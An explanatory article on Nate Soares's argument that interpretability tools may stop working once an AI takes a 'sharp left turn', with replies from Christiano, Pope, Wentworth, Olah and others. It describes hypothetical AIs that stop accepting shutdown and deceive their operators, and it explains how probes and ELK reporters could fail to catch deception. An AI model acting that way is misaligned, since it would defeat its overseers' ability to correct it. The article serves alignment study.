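# Nate Soares's doubt that interpretability of current AI models will carry over to far more capable ones

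## What Soares wrote about interpretability in 2022

Nate Soares is a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2022 he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In July of that year he published a long blog post about other researchers' plans for solving alignment. A short passage in it is about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Soares called for more of this research. But he doubted that its tools would keep working once an AI had become competent far beyond its training, or that people could use them to steer such an AI.

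Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he turned to alignment, according to *Nate Soares*, a short biography from Long Now Boston. He was MIRI's Executive Director until 2023, when MIRI announced that he had become President. He had worried for years about AI whose workings people could not read. In *2018 update our new research directions*, a strategy post he wrote with colleagues, Soares (2018) said he expected an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad competence at or above the human level, to be "too opaque to align in practice" if developers built it on principles like those of the systems of that time. MIRI was then looking for a different foundation for machine learning that would produce transparent systems from the start. The leading systems of 2022 were still built with the standard method of machine learning.

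### Training a network and reading it

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure called gradient descent sets the weights automatically. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L*(*w*) is the error, ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described the instruction at each step more simply as "Be a bit more like this data point next time".

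The error depends only on the network's output, so developers who train this way can end up with a system that writes essays or recognises tumours and not know how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, defines it as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand, ideally as explicit as pseudocode.

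Researchers look for features in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Features are patterns or directions in the activations that correspond to concepts. A neuron, which is a single number in a layer, usually doesn't stand for just one concept. The same neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation, as Bereska and Gavves describe it, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. A researcher who inspects the neurons one at a time will then see several concepts mixed together.

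By mid-2022, interpretability researchers had some striking results on small pieces of networks. Much of the early work came from Chris Olah. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts him among the first people to attempt a systematic interpretability programme. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah said that researchers understood some chunks of networks well enough to write the weights by hand. That is a demanding test, because weights based on a wrong theory of what a chunk does would fail.

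A second result from those years was that language models acquire induction heads rather suddenly during training. These components look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, took this as a sign that models may gain capabilities rapidly. However, this jump concerns one narrow skill, and Soares had much larger jumps in mind.

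### The sharp left turn

Soares's later doubts about interpretability depend on a prediction he made in June 2022, in a post titled *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected some team eventually to build an AI that becomes competent in domains far from those it was trained on, which is called capability generalization. This AI would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thought it would probably need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

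Soares predicted that when an AI system's abilities generalized, its alignment would fail to generalize with them. He called this event the "sharp left turn" and summed up his position as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread an animal's genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their circumstances both habits served fitness. An observer might have concluded that the apes were well aligned with it. When humans later became able to reason about fitness explicitly, they did not start eating and mating for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Their drives had matched fitness only under the old conditions.

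Soares also explained why he expected training to instill general skills more reliably than the intended goals. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, he argued, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about counting apples follow from the laws of arithmetic. He called good capabilities an "attractor well", meaning that systems that start in different places will develop the same skills if developers push them far enough. Those skills can serve many different goals, and nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer. He also thought that growing capability would work against training that taught a system to accept being switched off, because a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation.

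Soares imagines how this would look to the staff of a made-up company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow objectives in plain English, to let designated characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids fooling itself about bad situations, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly everything, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive its operators when that helps it.

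Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter, is one way the turn could happen, but Soares did not think it was necessary. Humans cannot redesign their own brains, yet they are more capable than chimpanzees.

Soares said he was summarising his position more than arguing for it, and the evidence he gave is thin. His analogy to evolution rests on a single example, since evolution produced human-level intelligence only once. He listed some replies he had heard, such as that natural selection did not optimize very intelligently, or that humans owe their lead to culture and no comparable advantage is left for an AI to discover. He did not rebut them in the post. He answered only that people who deny a hard problem are sure not to tackle it, which is true but does not show that the problem exists.

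Under Soares's model, AI systems would behave well before the turn, so good behaviour at that stage counts for little against the model. He admitted that people who were sceptical in 2022 were likely to stay sceptical until it was too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might watching AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without such a turn, though he could not say in advance which thresholds.

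### The July post and the passage on Nanda

Soares published the sequel, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, on 12 July 2022. In it, he went through more than a dozen approaches to alignment and asked whether each one deals with the sharp left turn. Most entries are short dialogues in which an imagined version of a researcher states a plan in a few lines and "Nate" replies.

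One plan Soares discussed was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He answered that nobody knew how to make truthfulness, or any other chosen property, survive the turn. Eric Drexler's plan was to divide AI into many narrow services, none of them dangerous alone. Soares saw this as an attempt to avoid the problem. He was more positive about John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that very different minds will arrive at similar ones. If that is right, people who understood the common format of these concepts could find them even in an alien mind. Soares doubted the hypothesis but welcomed the attempt, because success would solve a large part of the problem he cared about.

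He warned readers not to take the dialogues as reports. He wrote that the imaginary speakers "are not the same as the people themselves" and that he was probably misunderstanding some proposals or reducing them to stupider versions. He had shown drafts to only a few of the people concerned. Only the entry on Stuart Armstrong consists of real quotations, which he and a colleague had asked for. The warning was warranted, since one of the researchers behind the truthfulness proposal replied in the comments that it had never been meant to solve the hard part of alignment.

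The same caution applies to the entry on Nanda. He had been working with Olah at Anthropic, as Daniel Filan (2023) notes in a podcast introduction, and his list that spring gave 19 arguments that interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Soares gives the imagined Nanda one line: "What if we get a lot of interpretability?" The post doesn't mention Olah, so it isn't evidence of what Soares thought of Olah's work in particular. The 2018 strategy post does mention Olah, but only as a co-author of a general AI safety research agenda that Soares recommended to readers.

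Soares replied that a lot of interpretability would be great and that he endorsed building the tools. He then wrote that interpretability would solve the hard problems only if the field succeeded so wildly that three things held:

- (a) the tools "continue to work on fairly difficult concepts" in an AGI that has been through the sharp left turn;
- (b) that AGI has an architecture that makes it especially easy for people to aim it at a concept of their choosing;
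- (c) the tools give people such a deep understanding of "this alien mind" that they can use the understanding to aim it.

"I admit I'm skeptical of all three", he wrote. He put no probabilities on them.

The conditions overlap. To understand an AGI well enough to aim it, as (c) requires, people must have tools that work on it, and the AGI must be one they can aim. So (c) comes close to containing (a) and (b), which are separate points where the effort could fail. Elsewhere in the post, Soares uses the example of an AGI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers might learn to find the concept of diamond in an AGI's activations with perfect reliability, which would satisfy (a) for that concept. But if nothing in the AGI's design let them connect the concept to its goals, they still couldn't aim it at making diamond, and better tools could reveal that obstacle without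 removing it.

All this sets a very high bar, and someone who expects no sharp left turn has little reason to judge interpretability by it. Soares himself said that better interpretability tools would improve humanity's position even if they never met that bar. He expected interpretability to serve as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that dealt with the hard problem, but no such plan existed yet.

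He also complained that the field wasn't ambitious enough. As far as he could see, nobody was seriously trying to understand minds well enough to rebuild the first AGI into something people could aim, in whatever time they had after it arrived. Researchers were pursuing easier goals, and their progress was consistent with never reaching this harder one. If some of them did try to address the sharp left turn, he would count that as a real effort on the central problem, even without much hope that it would succeed.

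### Where interpretability stood in his ranking

In a footnote, Soares sorted the approaches by how much they might help with the core difficulty. Interpretability appears in two places. Another entry is concept extrapolation, Armstrong's programme, which aims to make an AI correctly extend the concepts it learned in training to new situations.

| Soares's count | His judgement | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
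| About 3 | They attack a part of the hard problem, but the parts are too small and progress is too slow to raise the odds much | Research that MIRI supports |
| About 1, "maybe 2" | They could help with the core difficulty if they succeed far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions; sufficiently ambitious interpretability |
| About 2 | They mostly do not help with the core difficulty but might provide small safety boosts | Current interpretability; concept extrapolation |
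| 9 or more | They assume the problem away or hope to avoid it | Truthful AI, AI services and others |

Soares expected these small boosts only if other research addressed the core difficulty. In the next footnote, he rated it "a bit more plausible" that interpretability would let people understand and aim one of the first AGIs than that natural abstractions would let them find concepts inside an AGI that were worth giving it as goals. He thought both were very unlikely but deserved a serious effort.

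Though faint, this praise put interpretability near the top of his list. He complained that most newcomers to the field pursued research with little bearing on the hard problem, and he named interpretability as an exception. But some "grim part" of him expected that people would use interpretability to make AI more capable long before it was good enough to deal with the sharp left turn.

Soares (2023) expanded on this worry the following year in a separate post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He repeated his support for interpretability and called it some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would speed up AI development much. But he expected that if researchers ever came to understand AI well enough to matter, they would first stumble on serious capability improvements,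 and he urged them to stop publishing before that happened.

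## Why the understanding might not carry over

In the passage on Nanda, Soares gives almost no reasons to doubt that interpretability tools would keep working in an AGI. He gives two in the same post's entry on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a reporter that truthfully states a model's internal knowledge. Such a reporter is a tool for reading a model, so his reasons are relevant to interpretability tools too, though he did not spell out the connection.

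In the plan as Soares understood it, developers train a second network, the "ELK head", alongside the AI while it grows into an AGI. The head reports when the AI starts to contemplate deceiving people. A third system uses those reports to expose the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent can remove it. Soares imagines the researcher Ryan Greenblatt defending the plan by saying that any procedure that can create an intelligent system should also be able to create its decoder. Paul Christiano, a leading ELK researcher, disputed Soares's objections in the comments.

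Together with his remarks about time, Soares's objections make an argument in four steps:

1. People build and check their tools on the AI systems they have, using concepts they already understand.
2. An AGI that takes the sharp left turn gains many abilities quickly, and perhaps not through the training that the tools were keeping pace with.
3. It does its most important thinking in new concepts, which the old tools cannot read.
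4. People do not have time to build new tools before the AGI does something irreversible.

If all four hold, people lose sight of what the AI is thinking just when they most need to know.

### Abilities from outside gradient descent

The ELK plan relies on gradient descent to produce the AI's abilities in small steps, so that developers can update the reporter and correct bad behaviour as they go. Soares replied that an AGI might get its latest abilities in some other way. Human technological knowledge built up in culture and textbooks, while human genes changed little. He expected many of an AI's gains to come from a similar snowballing process, which would make the AI more skilled but not more aligned.

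A complete account of a newborn's brain might explain how the child learns, but it wouldn't include the calculus the child learns years later. Similarly, someone who had reverse-engineered an AI's weights might understand how it learns and still not know what it worked out later while running. Researchers could still look for the AI's thoughts in its activations, but they could no longer count on those thoughts changing in small steps.

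### Scanning brains through evolution

Soares's other objection concerns concepts. He asks the reader to imagine observers who scan the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and want the animals to pursue inclusive genetic fitness. The animals eat out of hunger and cannot yet represent fitness as a concept, so the observers plan to correct them once the animals can. Meanwhile, the observers decode most of the visual cortex and have a decent idea of what an animal is visualising.

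In Soares's analogy, the observers' tools keep working as the mammals become primates. Then one species invents an internal language and a set of abstract concepts, and the tools are little help with its reasoning about topology. Soares expected an ELK head's abilities to "fall off a cliff" in the same way once an AI's capabilities generalized far outside its training.

In this story, the observers' old tools could presumably still decode what a person sees, because human vision works much like that of other primates. But their plan depended on noticing when the animals grasped the concept of fitness, and that concept arrives along with the others that the tools cannot read. An interpretability researcher might likewise still detect French text in an AGI but be unable to read its plans.

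Soares chose to give the observers tools for vision and then test them on mathematics. Observers with a general way of finding concepts in any brain might have done better. Wentworth is aiming for something like this in his work on natural abstractions.

Soares also considered a reporter that does keep up, which would have to decode an alien mind that is probably huge and messy. He thought this would take a lot of capability, quite plausibly the kind that people first get from systems that have taken the sharp left turn. In that case, the reporter would have taken the turn too, and its makers would need a way to keep it honest, which is the sort of problem they built it to solve.

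This dilemma assumes that a reader must be nearly as capable as the mind it reads. Checking is sometimes much easier than creating, as when a short program verifies a proof that took a mathematician years to find. But mathematicians write such proofs in a language with fixed rules, and nobody chooses the language an AGI thinks in.

### Methods, fitted tools and findings

How much this argument threatens interpretability depends on whether people hope to carry over methods, fitted tools or findings. A method is a technique, such as training a probe (a simple classifier that detects from a model's activations whether a concept is present) or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once). A fitted tool is one already trained on a particular model, such as a specific probe. A finding is a fact about a model, such as that it has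 induction heads.

Tools fitted to a particular model, such as probes, are the least likely to carry over. A new model starts from different random weights and may encode the same concept in a different direction, so an old probe can fail even without a sharp left turn. Researchers can usually train a new probe with little effort. Findings hold for later models that learn the same mechanisms, but an AGI could still have induction heads that explain very little of what it does.

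Interpretability methods are more likely to carry over than findings about current models. Training a probe requires examples labeled with the correct answers. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but somebody still has to work out what each feature means. Soares's argument applies to both of these steps, because people cannot label or name a concept they do not have.

A made-up example shows how a tool can fail while its method still works. The numbers do not come from Soares or a real model. Suppose a model's activations form two clouds, one for when it is being deceptive and one for when it is honest. The centres of the clouds are 4 standard deviations apart, and the noise is normally distributed and equal in every direction. The best probe measures how far an activation lies along the line between the centres and puts its boundary at the midpoint. Each centre is 2 standard deviations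 from the boundary, so the probe is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the AI changes so that the line joining the centres of the clouds rotates by an angle θ about its midpoint. Measured along the old line, each centre is now 2 cos θ from the old probe's boundary, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ).

| Rotation | Distance of each centre from the old boundary | Old probe | Refitted probe |
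|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 50.0% | 97.7% |

At 90°, the old probe does no better than chance. This is a realistic risk when a concept moves to an unrelated direction, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

The concept is as easy to detect as before, and refitting the probe restores its full accuracy. But refitting requires labelled examples, so people must know when the AI was being deceptive. With current models, they can often set up situations where they know the answer. They may be unable to do this for an AGI that deceives people in ways they have not thought of. They might not even notice that the old probe had failed, because it would still give answers and they would need labels to measure its accuracy.

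In a picture this simple, researchers could use statistics to find the two clouds again without any labels. They would still need outside knowledge to tell which cloud was the deceptive one, and in a real network they would have to sort through thousands of directions.

### Time and depth

Soares expected little time to build new tools once the first AGI exists, though he gave no figure. One source of pressure he mentioned is that the cost of building an unaligned AGI falls each year, so even if the first team were careful, others could soon build one too. By comparison, he thought the theoretical research MIRI supports would need about a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He also complained that interpretability researchers aim too low. If they explain only small parts of current models, they will have little to build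 on when an AGI arrives.

Ben West questioned the brain-scanning example in the comments on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post. He pointed out that scientists who study human brains spend much of their time on the brains of other animals, and asked whether Soares thought such work useless because someone could understand a chimpanzee brain perfectly and still fail to predict what humans do. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who helped Soares write the post, stressed depth and time in his reply.

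Bensinger answered on 27 September 2022 that this sounded too strong. He expected that Soares would simply say so if he saw no use in perfectly understanding how the language model GPT-3 or the game-playing program AlphaZero reasons. As Bensinger understood Soares's view, the problem was that most transparency research was neither seeking such deep understanding nor making meaningful progress toward it. Even if human thought turned out to be easier to understand than chimpanzee thought, understanding it would be a new problem, and people would have much less time to solve it.

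This is Bensinger's account of Soares's view, not Soares's own statement. It makes the claim more modest and easier to defend. A thorough understanding of today's models would help with later ones, but nobody has it yet or can count on having time to extend it.

### Is human evolution a good guide?

Soares uses an analogy with evolution to support the idea that abilities can surge while the original training process barely advances. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the analogy in his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope agrees that humans rapidly surpassed other animals, but he attributes this to a peculiarity of evolution that AI training does not share.

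What an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Culture then let people hand down some of what they had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 got through, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, humans leapt ahead because they stopped losing nearly everything they learned, and their brains did not need to improve suddenly.

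AI developers do not discard learning on this scale. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, they would have to build one learning process inside another, leave human values out of the inner one's objective, give the inner process about a billion times more optimization power than the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can't learn anything about their own cars from the explosions. Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast, for example by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. But he expects a less abrupt jump than the human one, and more chance to experiment along the way.

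A commenter on Soares's post called the genetic bottleneck a strange and contingent feature of animal evolution. The commenter added that other animals also accumulate important knowledge outside their genes, since chimpanzees raised without their group's culture apparently die in the wild.

That last observation is also a problem for Pope, because if chimpanzees pass on skills, the existence of culture cannot by itself explain why only humans advanced so far. A defender of Pope could answer that animal traditions stay about the same size from one generation to the next, while human culture keeps growing. But something allowed human culture to keep growing, and if it was a change in how humans think, the explanation is closer to Soares's.

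AI training has also moved a little toward the two-level arrangement that Pope thought no sane developer would build. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they do more between updates to their weights than earlier models did. Much of that work is in English, though, so people can follow it without special tools if the text reflects what the model is really doing.

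Even if Pope is right about evolution, his view gives little reason to expect interpretability to carry over. He expects most alignment techniques to keep working as AI improves, with some ordinary re-engineering, but he makes a major exception for techniques that depend on the internal details of trained models, such as mechanistic interpretability. Convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, require different interpretability techniques from transformers, the design behind most language models, and probably contain different kinds of circuits. Pope gives this as one reason he is more sceptical of mechanistic interpretability as an approach to alignment.

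Pope's doubt depends only on engineers changing the design of their networks, which they already do from time to time. Researchers can respond by building new tools if they have time and labelled examples. Soares's argument is more worrying because he expects the change to be too sudden for that, and this expectation is the part of his argument that depends most on the analogy with evolution.

### Soares's later statements

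In his 2023 post on the dangers of publishing, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a network of researchers from different organizations who would share insights freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He admitted that secrecy would slow the research. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities work private.

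Soares raised a problem of timing in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, another 2023 post. People have to learn to aim AI before they build unaimed superintelligences, and he no longer thought it feasible to finish the alignment work first. He expected interpretability to reveal flaws in an AI's architecture before it revealed that the AI was misdirected. Developers could presumably fix those flaws and get a more capable AI, so interpretability could make the timing worse even if its tools carried over perfectly.

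In 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's communications team assembled the book's online resources, so the wording may not be Soares's own. One page, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible.

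OceanGate relied on acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of trouble in the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the instruments showed a permanent change in the strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023 and killed everyone aboard.

According to the book's resources, AI researchers also lack a theory for interpreting their measurements. They do not know how an AI's thoughts will change as it gets smarter, or which parts of its thinking they would need to monitor. The worry in the brain-scanning story is different, because there the tools give observers little information. OceanGate's instruments worked and gave the company a warning eleven months before the disaster, so that example supports taking measurements as well as cautioning against relying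 on them.

The same page mentions laboratory experiments in which researchers induced AI systems to try to kill their operators. Nobody can yet tell how much those systems were role-playing and how much they were thinking strategically. That question is about existing models, and reading their internals is one of the more promising ways to answer it.

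## How interpretability researchers and others answer

Several of the researchers whose plans Soares criticised replied in the comments on his post, but Olah and Nanda do not appear to have done so. Both have discussed elsewhere whether people will be able to interpret more powerful models, but Olah's best-known account came three years before Soares's post, and Nanda's later statements are mostly about the field's own results.

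### Shah and Ngo doubt the turn

Soares's post covers Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, in a single entry. Soares imagines that their plan is to train the AI with some care "and hope for the best".

In his reply, Shah split Soares's view into two claims. The first is that almost any AGI will have roughly the same internal structure for its capabilities, unless its makers understand intelligence deeply. The second is that an AI will therefore at some point go from being muddled overall to having clean capabilities and muddled alignment. Shah thought this unlikely. He did not find the evolution analogy compelling, and he had struggled to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident.

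Shah agreed, though, that if a sharp left turn did happen, his own approaches, including mechanistic interpretability, would help little unless they succeeded wildly, to the point of mastering intelligence. He also agreed that interpretability was unlikely to get that far. He and Soares therefore disagree mainly about whether to plan for a sharp left turn, and hardly at all about whether interpretability would still work after one. Shah said he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he expected.

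Shah also suggested that the turn might be avoidable, because capabilities could perhaps take many structures. The deadly one, an AI that single-mindedly maximizes some quantity, may be only the default, and stronger oversight during training might produce a different one. Shah wanted overseers to check the AI's reasoning as well as its results for problems, and interpretability could help them do that while the AI is still readable. But neither Shah nor Soares gave evidence about how many structures are possible.

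Ngo tentatively put his credence in Soares's view at about 20%. He objected mainly to Soares's confidence. He hoped for ideas nobody had thought of yet, and admitted this made his position frustrating to argue with. He was also unsure how far past human level a turn would come, so he suspected people had more leeway than Soares believed. If AI systems reach human level well before the turn, people could use them to build better tools, which would weaken the last step of Soares's argument. Still, a 20% chance is high for a disaster of this size, and Ngo agreed that more people should work on the case where alignment is hard.

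### Christiano asks for an example

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed ELK, wrote the longest reply. Soares had predicted that an AI's concepts would develop beyond what the reporter could interpret. Christiano answered that Soares had misunderstood the reporter. He said ARC considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it, rather than imagining one AI examining another and trying to decode it.

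This resembles proof by induction. Let *R*ₜ be the reporter for the model after *t* training steps. If people have a truthful *R*₀, and can always use a truthful *R*ₜ to get a truthful *R*ₜ₊₁, they will have a truthful reporter at every stage, however strange the model becomes. New concepts would not by themselves make the model unreadable, because nobody would have to decode them all at once. This is the best answer to the brain-scanning story, in which the observers kept using their old tools. However, this was a goal of ARC's research, and ARC had no reliable method for even one of these steps.

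The induction also works only if the model changes little between updates. Another commenter described a view Soares might hold, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights and the AI then thinks and learns "for a billion subjective seconds" before the next adjustment. A sharp left turn could then happen between two updates.

Christiano had considered several ways an AI might gain abilities like this. It might search internally for better hypotheses or strategies, reason about how to think better, or design new algorithms. Patterns of thought that gain influence might also spread inside it, as genes spread through a population. He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. An internal search is much like gradient descent, so whatever aligns the outer process might also align the inner one, if training teaches the AI to apply it. He found the spread of influential patterns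 harder to handle, because the AI has less control over it. He expected an AI that was aligned so far to try to stay aligned when deliberately changing how it thinks.

If that last answer is right, it would also help with interpretability, since a cooperative AI could explain its new concepts to people. But Soares expects the AI will only look aligned before the turn, and a misaligned AI would not have the same reason to help.

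Christiano's main complaint was that Soares was too vague. He asked Soares for a specific kind of thinking an AI might do that would defeat ARC's methods. ARC's researchers write down ways in which abilities could extend far beyond training, such as longer chains of valid deduction, or trial and error in a new environment. They then check whether a proposed solution would extend with those abilities. Christiano also anticipated the objection that people can only write down examples they understand. He replied that researchers can take a fact about reasoning that humans discovered partly by luck and ask whether their method would still have worked if nobody had discovered it.

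Wentworth objected that the hard part may be finding a faithful concrete version of the problem. In that case, researchers who work only on the parts they can state clearly would miss it. He compared Christiano to someone who says we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial is complete.

Christiano answered that he wanted examples rather than formal definitions. Alignment strategies already fail for reasons people can describe, such as deception or a mismatch between human and AI concepts. He knew of no strategy that overcame all of these problems and then failed for a reason that only a sharp left turn could explain. Wentworth seems to have been largely persuaded, as the next reply in the exchange was "I basically buy it."

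Christiano is right that a general worry gives researchers little to work on. But the lack of an example is only weak evidence that a reporter would keep up with a more capable model, because people are bad at describing thinking that is beyond them. He granted that a sharp left turn would matter for ELK if it stopped a reporter from generalizing from questions people can answer to questions they cannot. People also have no labels for checking a probe on the questions they cannot answer.

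### What tools would need to survive the turn

Wentworth accepts more of Soares's worry than the others do, and he has tried to say what would meet it. A reader asked in the comments what an ambitious interpretability programme aimed at the sharp left turn would look like, and Wentworth named three requirements:

1. The tools must keep working, without much new effort each time, when developers change the architecture or training method, or when the AI's ontology (the set of concepts in which it represents the world) shifts while it is running.
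2. There must be a robust tie between the structures people find in the AI and things people understand. These could be mathematical, such as a search process, or things in the outside world. A loose correlation is not enough.
3. People need a guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses the structures they can read.

The third requirement adds to Soares's own conditions, because a tool could correctly read every concept it looks at and still miss a plan that the AI forms elsewhere. Wentworth also warned that understanding 100 parts separately does not amount to understanding the system they make up. If it did, we would already understand neural networks, since each weight is just a number.

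Wentworth hoped to meet these requirements with mathematics. His "selection theorems" would show that certain readable structures arise in capable systems whatever their architecture, and theorems about natural abstractions would tie those structures to human concepts. The theorems about natural abstractions might even provide the guarantee, because if natural abstractions capture all the information that matters at a distance, an AI gains nothing by thinking in other terms. That would defeat the third step of Soares's argument, because even if the AGI had new concepts, they would be in a format that people had learned to read. However, Wentworth was describing what the theorems would need to prove, and Soares did not believe the central hypothesis.

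In August 2022 Wentworth proposed a way to aim an AI with such tools, which he called retargeting the search. He supposed that a capable AI will contain a general search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan. The AI would use this process for many different subgoals, so the goal has to be replaceable. Researchers would find the process inside the AI, find the AI's own representation of the goal they prefer, and substitute it for the current goal. In Soares's diamond example, they would find the AI's concept of diamond and make it the goal of the search.

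This would address both of Soares's conditions, including the second, that the AGI be easy to aim. Researchers could also do it after training, so they would not have to rely on training to instill the right goal. But the proposal fails if the AI has no such slot, for example because its planning is spread over thousands of specialised habits. It also leaves open which goal people should choose.

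In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the post, Michael Cohen suggested trying to work out what corvids, the family of birds that includes crows, are saying to each other as a test. He thought almost none of the interpretability research he had seen was progress toward reading an AGI in a way that mattered. His test resembles the hard case more closely than most experiments on language models do, because nobody can supply the birds' concepts in advance. But corvids are not trying to hide anything, and researchers can take as long as they like.

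### Olah's curve

Olah thought about how readability changes with capability well before Soares raised the issue. Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long discussions with him, but warned that the account was his own interpretation. Olah believed that people could in principle turn a neural network into code they understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network.

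Olah sketched a curve of how easy models are to read as they grow stronger. A very simple model, such as a linear regression, is easy to read because it is only a list of coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are much harder. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and instead use confused ones that only roughly approximate them. Still stronger models can express the right concepts, which makes them easier to read again. He had seen this in image recognition, where InceptionV1 was more readable than the earlier and weaker AlexNet. He expected readability to keep improving until models reached roughly human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making the models harder to read.

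Olah, one of the field's leading optimists, expected much the same loss of readable concepts as Soares did. They differ about what happens before that loss, because on Olah's curve models become easier to read as they approach AGI. Hubinger inferred that interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. People would have some time to use readable AGI-level systems if progress is gradual, but an AGI that takes a sharp left turn may stay readable too briefly for that to help.

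Hubinger doubted that the most capable models had to be harder to interpret. He thought the predicted drop in readability came from assuming that people would work unaided, and that a person working with AI assistants might keep up. Those assistants would need to be trustworthy, and Soares had raised the same difficulty about a reporter that keeps pace with an AGI.

The evidence behind the curve is slight. In the comments on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post about whether the curve applies to language models, its maker acknowledged that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". He had since noticed, though not systematically, that a handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. He found large convolutional models perhaps slightly easier than that, AlexNet noticeably easier,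 and InceptionV1 easier still. All of these are narrow image models, so they provide no evidence about the predicted fall in interpretability beyond human level.

He gave other possible explanations for the rise. Larger models may have less superposition. Models trained on small datasets may memorise odd details, which then look like nonsense. Or the pattern may be specific to vision.

Nanda thought the curve did not hold for language. In an exchange quoted in the same post, he pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author had supposed that large language models were still in the curve's valley and would become clearer later. That could be true, but it makes the curve difficult to refute, because anyone can place a hard-to-interpret model in the valley.

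Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence of superposition in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, attributes this to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

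Cammarata's result weakens Olah's original explanation, since the network became readable without becoming bigger. The result is still encouraging, because engineers made the changes to help deep networks learn, and readability improved as a side effect. Pope had expected new architectures to break interpretability tools.

Larger models may also be harder to interpret because they use more neurons for each token, or piece of text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need per token to predict almost as well as with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, the whole computation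 might still be harder to follow, as Wentworth had warned.

Other researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

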